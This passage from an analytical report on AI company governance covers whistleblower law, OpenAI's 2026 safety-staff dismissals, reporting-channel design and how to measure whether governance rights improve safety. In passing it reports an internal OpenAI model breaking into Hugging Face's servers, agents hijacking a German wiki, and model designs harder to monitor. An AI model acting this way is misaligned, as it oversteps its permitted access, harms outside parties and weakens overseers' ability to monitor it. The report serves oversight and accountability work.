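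Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, have written in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the Senate referred the bill to its health, education and labour committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will need to start over with a new one.

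Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders and suppliers' staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and reply within three months. Unlike the American laws, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public, mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It is unclear how much the directive helps someone employed in San Francisco.

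American securities law is narrower but offers stronger incentives to report. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports to the SEC of possible securities violations, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards. Those awards are worth 10% to 30% of the penalties when penalties exceed $1 million. Staff at listed companies, which now include Anthropic, have further protection against retaliation if they report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

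Plover's poison test could become a securities matter if Plover told investors that every model had passed its safety tests when its officers knew that one had failed. The test alone is not a securities matter, so a company that makes detailed public claims about safety gives its employees more legal protection than one that makes none.

### Three reports with little protection

Plover is probably too small for SB 53, so suppose that it has grown enough for the Act to apply.

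Suppose an AI company, Plover, pays a freelance tester to attack its models, and she finds that the test environment has an open connection to the internet. She tells Plover's head of safety, who cancels her contract. SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect employees, and she is a contractor, so she probably has no claim under either. She would have had a claim in New York if she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. Plover's salespeople and product engineers are only slightly better off. SB 53 doesn't cover them because assessing catastrophic risks is not their job, so they have to rely on the general law and point to a suspected violation.

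**A lawful but dangerous decision.** The engineer's tests suggest that the new model would help someone poison a household but not a town. The directors read her report and release the model anyway, which is legal. If she takes her concern to the attorney general, SB 53 may not protect her, because the danger is well below the law's threshold of 50 casualties. She would do better to check whether Plover has broken a promise in its published safety framework, since that could violate SB 53.

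A dispute at OpenAI in early 2026 shows how little protection employees can have when they object to a lawful product. The company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow pornographic content, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by CNN (2026). KFGO reported that OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". It is unclear whether her objection played any part. Even if it did, SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because an unwise product does not necessarily create a catastrophic risk.

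**A report to an outside evaluator.** Plover's engineer sends her results to a nonprofit that tests AI models, because nobody at Plover has answered her. California protects staff when they go to the government or to others within the company, "not when they disclose information to private third parties or the press", according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He added that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. The federal bill would not protect her either, because it covers only reports to government bodies, Congress and people within the company.

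### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, a few weeks after the discovery of OpenAI's exit agreements, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

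They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to prohibit or punish criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns openly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter's signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness while giving few details. The lack of detail made the letter weak evidence that OpenAI was unsafe. It was less of a reason to reject what the signatories wanted, since people who believe a confidentiality agreement prevents them from giving details can hardly give them. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios'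 *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

The experience of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, suggests why some staff did not trust such channels. He had written a memo arguing that the company protected its model weights poorly against foreign spies, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. The main official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, which OpenAI treated as a leak. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. If his account of the warning is right, though, the company punished him for taking his concerns to the board, the internal body with the most power to act on them.

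### What the companies have published

The first of the four requests has had the most success. OpenAI dropped its lifelong ban on criticism, and Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but it does not require a channel to an independent organisation. The request for protection after going public has made the least progress in the United States, although the EU directive comes close to meeting it.

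The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The other developers' public commitments were scattered through codes of conduct and safety frameworks.

| Company | Main public commitments | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy, published in October 2024, and an anonymous hotline | Unclear rules on working with outside safety groups, according to the staff it dismissed in 2026 |
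| Anthropic | Anonymous reports of breaches of its safety policy, with complaints about the officer in charge going to directors (May 2025) | A hazard that breaches no policy may fall outside it |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which bans retaliation and offers a helpline | Written for misconduct in general, not for dangerous models |
| Meta | A company-wide code of conduct with similar terms | The same |
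| xAI | A statement in its 2025 risk framework that staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | Very short, and limited to imminent threats |

All of them except Meta have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter gives examples of a healthy "risk culture", which include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. The example about retaliation covers dangers that break no law, so it is broader than most of the statutes. But because it is only an example, an employee could not easily enforce it.

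Reports to a helpline that mostly handles harassment and bribery probably go to lawyers and personnel staff, who can protect an employee from her manager but would struggle to tell whether a strange test result is an emergency. Anthropic's policy is better designed in this respect because reports go to someone whose job is model safety. OpenAI's policy is easier for outsiders to assess because they can read all of it.

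### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

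OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations but did not say what they were or link them to METR.

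OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

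Each of the three gave a different account of what had happened:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She says she then clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
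- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that senior leaders and board members knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

In their joint letter of 8 October, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a news article about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own work on limiting such designs. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

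Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three employees, that two of them had investigated its worst known safety incident, or that their work involved outside groups. The two sides disagree about whether the employees broke the rules, how clear the rules were, and why OpenAI chose dismissal. The public has seen neither the investigation nor the messages, and disappearing messages may have left little record. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but these also erase evidence that could clear an innocent employee.

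The disagreement may stem partly from unclear rules. The researchers wrote in their letter that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. Nolan reports that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood six days of access after the Hugging Face incident, so Greenblatt worked for an organisation that the company itself had let in. Employees and security staff could reasonably have disagreed about which conversations with him were permitted. That would not explain Wang's case, which she describes as a mistake that she reported herself. If her account is complete, dismissal seems extreme, but OpenAI has not confirmed that the email was its only reason.

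If Korbak is right about why OpenAI dismissed him, SB 53 probably does not protect him, because it does not cover disclosures to METR. He would have a stronger claim if he could show that raising a safety concern with his managers contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened. METR was among the four organisations that began working on site in November. Their other fear, that former colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check, because employees would also be silent if they had nothing to report. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI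 had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

### Secrets worth keeping

OpenAI has good reasons to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal reports that, shortly before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A stolen model design could help a rival or a foreign government catch up, which would push every laboratory to move faster. If the law protected reports to any private group that called itself a safety organisation, a competitor could set one up to collect secrets, so Bullock's doubts about extending the law that far are reasonable.

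But companies also keep quiet about things that are merely embarrassing. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers found out. The site's owners needed to know, and telling them would have revealed little about how OpenAI builds its models.

Most safety reports can omit dangerous details. For example, "Plover skipped its poison test before the March release" gives a regulator enough to start asking questions but wouldn't help a poisoner. A report that the test environment is open to the internet is more sensitive, because an attacker could exploit the opening until Plover fixes it. The engineer should tell Plover and the government immediately, but not the press.

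Federal law already protects employees and contractors from trade secret liability when they confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it does not stop a company from firing the person who made the report.

A company could name in advance the outside evaluators that staff may approach, have those evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and list the few subjects that staff need permission to discuss with them, such as model weights and unreleased designs. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. Such rules would also protect the company, because an employee who broke them could not claim to have misunderstood them.

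### What a sound channel needs

Protection from retaliation is of little use if nobody acts on the report. In their October letter to Altman, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the executives had the power to act on the warning but a commercial reason not to, so the employees needed somewhere else to take it.

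SB 53's anonymous channel might not have helped. The law requires companies to share reports with directors only once a quarter, so a report made in late May might not have reached them until late August, about six weeks after the break-in. A company can do much better than this legal minimum without a new law.

| | Minimum under SB 53 | A better rule for Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Whoever the company chooses | The safety committee's own technical staff, who can ask the committee to halt a release |
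| Deadline | None for acting on it | Two working days to decide whether to pause the work |
| Reply | A monthly update | Written reasons within seven days |
| Route past the manager | Accused officers and directors do not receive the report | Nobody in the employee's chain of command can close it |

If the reply is late or the engineer disagrees with it, she should be able to take the same report to the charity or to an approved evaluator. Plover's contracts would promise her the same protection as for a report made inside the company, and would also cover contractors and reports of dangers that break no law. Handling the reports would take less than half of one person's working time if staff made 50 a year and each took two days to examine.

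Anonymity offers less protection when few people know about the problem. If only four people saw the poison test, an anonymous report about it leaves four suspects, and the chief executive may guess who wrote it from the wording. Plover therefore also needs a rule about dismissals. Before it dismisses anyone who has made a report in the past year, or anyone on the safety staff, it should give the employee its reasons in writing and let the safety committee review them. In urgent cases, it could cut off the employee's access to its systems immediately and keep paying her until the review is over.

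Some employees might file a weak report to delay a deserved dismissal. The committee can approve those dismissals quickly, so the delay would cost only a week or two of extra salary. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in October, the SSC would have read the evidence against Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and their answers to it, before a guard took Korbak's badge.

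## Judging whether an arrangement makes a company safer

Plover now has a charity that elects directors, a committee that can halt a release, and contracts that protect staff who report problems. If Plover then goes three years without a serious accident, that alone wouldn't show that the new rules made it safer, because it might have been just as safe without them.

### What would count as evidence

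An assessor can look for a decision that changed because someone used a right, or for a difference in safety outcomes between companies with the right and companies without it. The SSC's two requests to delay a model are evidence of changed decisions, but they would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew that OpenAI's officers had wanted to release those models sooner.

Founders who worry about dangerous models are more likely to create a trust, but they would probably test their models carefully without one. Companies with trusts would then have better safety records even if the trusts did nothing. Public pressure can also make a useless right look effective. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 amid criticism of the Hugging Face breach, so it might have done so whatever powers the SSC had. Even a careless company can go years without a serious accident if it is lucky.

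A changed decision is weaker evidence that an arrangement works if the change was likely to happen anyway. Suppose an assessor thinks Plover's committee is equally likely to have real power or none. She expects Plover to delay a release in 60% of years if the committee has real power and in 40% if it has none, because chip shortages and complaints from journalists can cause delays in either case. Seeing a delay in one year should raise her confidence that the committee has real power only from 50% to 60%.

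Now suppose she finds emails in which the chief executive argues against the delay and then gives way to the committee. She would expect such emails in 30% of years if the committee has real power, but in only 3% if it has none. Her confidence that the committee has real power should therefore rise to 91%. The best evidence that a right carries real power is a documented disagreement that its holder won.

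Some effective rights cause few disagreements, because officers who expect an objection change their plans first. The assessor can look for these changes in successive drafts of a launch plan. She should also check what happened during a delay. If Plover waited eight weeks and then released the same model with the same safeguards, the committee delayed the release but probably didn't make it safer.

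### Why comparing AI companies will take years

Suppose three AI companies have a certain information right and three do not. Those without it average one serious incident a year, and those with it average half as many. Together the six average 4.5 incidents a year, two-thirds of them at the companies without the right. If the right made no difference, the expected share would be one-half.

The problem is then like telling a biased coin from a fair one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for how many incidents they need:

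n = [1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)]² ÷ (⅔ − ½)²

The numerator is about 1.89 and the denominator is about 0.028, so n is about 68. At 4.5 incidents a year, collecting 68 incidents would take about 15 years.

| Yearly incidents per company, without and with the right | Incidents needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.75 | 382 | 73 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 68 | 15 |
| 1 and 0.25 | 19 | 5 |
| 10 and 5 | 68 | 1.5 |

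A single year's figures are close to useless. Even if the right halves the number of incidents, there is a 32% chance that the three companies with it will have at least as many incidents in the first year as the three without it.

Fifteen years is also optimistic, because the formula assumes that the companies differ only in this one right, when they also differ in size, products and caution. An assessor who allows for those differences has only six data points, one per company. Six companies can be divided into three with the right and three without it in 20 ways. If the right had no effect, the three best records would fall in the same group by chance in 2 of those 20 cases, or 10%. Even a perfect split between the groups would therefore miss the 5% standard, however long the assessor waited.

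One possible measure, listed in the last row of the table, is the number of near misses, which are more common than accidents. But the recorded number depends on how many each company discloses. If one company has five near misses and discloses 90% of them, while another has ten and discloses 45%, both disclose 4.5 on average and look equally safe.

A company can learn faster by experimenting on itself. Plover could plant harmless mock alerts and choose at random whether each one goes up through four managers or straight to the committee's staff. If 66% of the alerts sent through managers arrive and 95% of those sent directly do, about 28 drills on each route would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 56 drills would take just over a year at one a week. They would not test whether the directors would halt a profitable launch because of a warning that reached them.

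### Worker representatives on boards

Other industries offer larger samples. Some laws there also gave a right to certain companies and not to others, so which companies had it did not depend on their founders' good intentions.

Germany used to require stock corporations to give a third of their board seats to workers' representatives. A reform dropped this requirement for companies incorporated after August 1994 but kept it for slightly older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared the two groups and found no effect on wages, but found that companies with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% larger.

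These results count against the fear that directors who represent non-shareholders will drain a company of money or discourage investment. They probably also apply to an AI company that gives outsiders a minority of board seats. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic, where the Trust elects four of seven directors, and they are not about safety.

Finland provides a closer test of an information right. From 1991, workers in companies with at least 150 employees could demand representation and negotiate its form with the company. If they couldn't agree, workers got 20% of the seats on a board or management body. Workers' representatives usually joined the management team, where fewer than 2% of them could vote. One representative described the job as providing information, because "everything comes already decided".

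*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149, and followed both groups until 1997.

| Outcome | Effect of being above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | About 7% higher |
| Workers leaving for unemployment or out of work altogether, per year | About 2 percentage points lower |
| Workers moving to another job | No clear effect |
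| Workers over 40 with a long sickness absence | No effect (0.2 points lower, with a standard error of 0.3) |

The sickness figure is the only one here that measures health or safety, and Harju and colleagues conclude that they can rule out even small improvements. That is true of the average company above the threshold, but less so of a company that gained a representative. Many companies crossed the threshold in later years, and only about half of those affected took up the right because of the law. When both facts are taken into account, the data cannot rule out a fall in the sickness rate from 8% to about 4%.

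The Finnish workers also had less to gain in safety than the public has from an AI company's board. Establishments with at least ten employees already had to elect a health and safety representative, and by 2009 nearly all the larger ones had one, so another channel may have added little.

The drop in job losses is the most useful result for AI companies. It remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, but they do not list the productivity gain among the results that remained significant. Avoiding layoffs was one of the representatives' main goals, and they seem to have had some success without votes. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so the effect may be smaller in normal years. Harju and colleagues reported the same pattern in their 2025 published version.

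An observer without a vote may therefore change a company's decisions, but probably mainly on the subjects she cares about most. An employee representative on Plover's board might save jobs without asking about the poison test. If the company wants an observer to protect outsiders, it should choose her for that purpose and give her the test results.

### Reports from employees

Directors can also get information from reports sent up the hierarchy. American listed companies have had to provide an internal reporting system since 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

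In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two professors gave figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. Companies that used their internal whistleblowing systems one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Heavy use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

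This doesn't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems heavily were also more profitable, and the larger ones tended to have better governance, so good management could explain both the heavier use and the fewer lawsuits. Companies may also avoid lawsuits by settling complaints quietly, without reducing harm. More than half the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety.

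One lesson that does carry over to AI companies is that a rise in internal reports doesn't by itself show that a company has become more dangerous. An assessor who assumes it does gives managers a reason to discourage reports. If Plover's hotline received 40 reports last year and a similar company's received none, the second company deserves closer questioning.

*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on companies that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper treats as the usual situation. The paper also warns that such systems can create a false impression of compliance. The experiment leaves out careers and loyalty, so its result is only a warning, but it is still relevant to OpenAI, whose executives reportedly let tests continue after two employees warned them about poor monitoring.

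Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested real hotlines by sending four inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies. He met an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email, at a fifth of them, and about 10% did not respond in time. He also cites government figures showing that 83% of people who used the Securities and Exchange Commission's own hotline had first raised the matter inside their company. This suggests that people who go to regulators have usually tried their employer first, but it does not show that most internal reports fail, because the figure leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem.

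### Who exposes wrongdoing

A company could concentrate on giving information to people with formal oversight duties if those people detected most problems. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how each reported fraud at a large American company between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed 19% of the cases, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 6%. People with an explicit duty to find fraud exposed only 35% of cases before a 2002 law strengthened corporate oversight, and slightly more than half afterwards.

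In the version published in 2010, Dyck and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to access to information and partly to money and reputation. In the earlier version, they found that rewards for exposing frauds against the government led to more detection without more frivolous lawsuits. The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show who misses the most fraud.

Access to information matters at least as much in an AI company, where few outsiders can see what happens during training. The incidents of 2026 fit the pattern so far, since outsiders found both the attack on Hugging Face and the hijacked German wiki before OpenAI disclosed them. The finding about rewards applies less well, because the government pays those rewards from money it recovers, and an employee who reports a dangerous but lawful model gives it nothing to recover. An AI company or a legislature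 would have to fund the rewards another way.

### Owners and injuries

Ritter's figures on dual-class companies measure returns to shareholders, while research on workplace injuries measures harm directly. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw studied injury rates at American workplaces after private equity firms bought their listed parent companies. The rates fell substantially and stayed lower.

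This finding is some evidence against the view that profit-seeking owners neglect safety. It is consistent with one argument for founder control, that stock market pressure discourages spending on safety. But a buyout can also bring new managers, debts and equipment, so the study does not isolate the effect of voting control.

The result may not apply to harm outside the company. Workplace injuries raise an employer's insurance premiums and reduce its output, so a new owner can make money by preventing them. Plover may never pay for a poisoning that someone carried out with its model's help, so its owner would have much less financial reason to prevent one.

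### What the AI Safety Index measures

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The governance and accountability category, one of six, has four indicators. Three cover the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, and how good that policy is. Only the fourth, on reporting culture and track record, is mainly about the company's conduct.

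| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | What the index records about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | No publicly known case of retaliation |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | An engineer's claim that Google dismissed him for protesting against military work, which Google disputes |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
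| xAI | F | 1.0 | A leak by staff worried about the use of their faces to train a model |

The first three have almost the same policy scores, so their different grades must reflect structure, conduct or the reviewers' judgement. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The index does reflect some gaps between companies' documents and their conduct. For example, Meta scored 8 out of 10 for its rules on reporting AI dangers, but the reviewers marked it down for suppressing dissent.

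The index mostly describes documents when it covers company structure. Its entry on Anthropic, carried over from 2025, explains how the Trust would come to elect a majority of the board. It does not mention that the Trust had left one of its four seats empty since May. The entry on OpenAI describes the SSC's role but omits the two delays that Kolter had described in court three weeks before the cut-off. An assessor can learn more about how the two bodies work from the vacancy and the delays than from their founding documents.

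The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. When it found no information about part of a whistleblowing policy, it gave a zero, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a bad policy. Two of its ten indicators on information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. A careful company could reasonably decline either.

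The index can still be useful. It recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the index on 7 July, and four days later an internal OpenAI model began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. This was not an exact prediction, because the recommendation was about staff use and the breach happened during testing, but the reviewers had noticed that safety checks concentrated on public releases. Their written comments were more informative than OpenAI's grade for risk assessment, a C+ that tied with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the highest.

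An investor or regulator can use the index to find missing policies and choose which questions to ask. The grades are not evidence that a governance right has prevented harm, because nobody has shown that companies with better grades have fewer incidents. The small sample size makes that hard to show soon.

### A checklist for an outside assessor

The test of effective control shows who could decide a given question. To judge whether a right has improved safety, an assessor needs records of what people did with it. A company may refuse to hand over some of these records, but its directors can demand most of them, as can a regulator or attorney general with investigative powers.

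**Documents to request**

| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| Charter, bylaws, trust and voting agreements, with all amendments | Who can remove the right, and whether its holder has to agree |
| Papers sent to the committee, with the raw test results behind them | What the officers left out, and how long the results took to arrive |
| A log of the holder's requests for information | How long answers took, and how often the officers refused |
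| Every draft of each launch plan | Whether a date or safeguard changed after an objection |
| The holder's budget and staff list | Who hires the staff and sets their pay |
| Figures on internal reports | Response times, outcomes and complaints of retaliation |
| Contracts for money and computing | What a delay would cost, and who could punish it |

The figures on internal reports may not exist. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies a zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. A company that starts collecting such figures could also survey its staff anonymously. The institute's suggested good practice is for at least 70% of staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

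**Events to trace**

A company will naturally offer its best example, so the assessor should choose the cases herself:

1. Every major release in the past year, including those that nobody delayed. If the committee approved 12 of 12 at the first meeting, she should ask what it would have taken to stop one.
2. The worst incident, from the first person who noticed something odd to the first director who heard about it. She should write down each date and each person who decided not to pass it on.
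3. The last open disagreement between the officers and the holder of the right, and who gave way.
4. A warning that turned out to be wrong. How managers treated the person who raised it affects whether the next one speaks up.
5. The most recent departures from the safety staff. She should speak to the people who left, after checking that their contracts allow it.

For each event in which a right may have made the company safer, an evaluator should ask the company's officers and the holder of the right separately what would have happened without the right. If both say the company would have acted less safely, and documents from the time support them, good intentions and public pressure become less likely explanations for what the company did.

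**Signs that a right exists only on paper**

- The holder learns about releases or incidents from the news.
- A seat that the holder can fill has been empty for months.
- The officers choose which results the holder sees, and she has no staff to check them.
- Nobody can name a decision that changed because of the right, or a plan that officers altered because they expected an objection.
- The company can complete the action before the holder could meet to stop it.
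- The people whom the right is supposed to restrain can abolish it by themselves.
- The hotline doesn't work. The assessor can copy Soltes's method and send it a question.
- The company has hundreds of employees and no internal safety reports.

A new committee may show several of these signs only because it has not yet had anything to decide. The assessor should record what she finds and ask the company to write down which test results would make it delay its next model. A year later, she can compare these records with what the company did.
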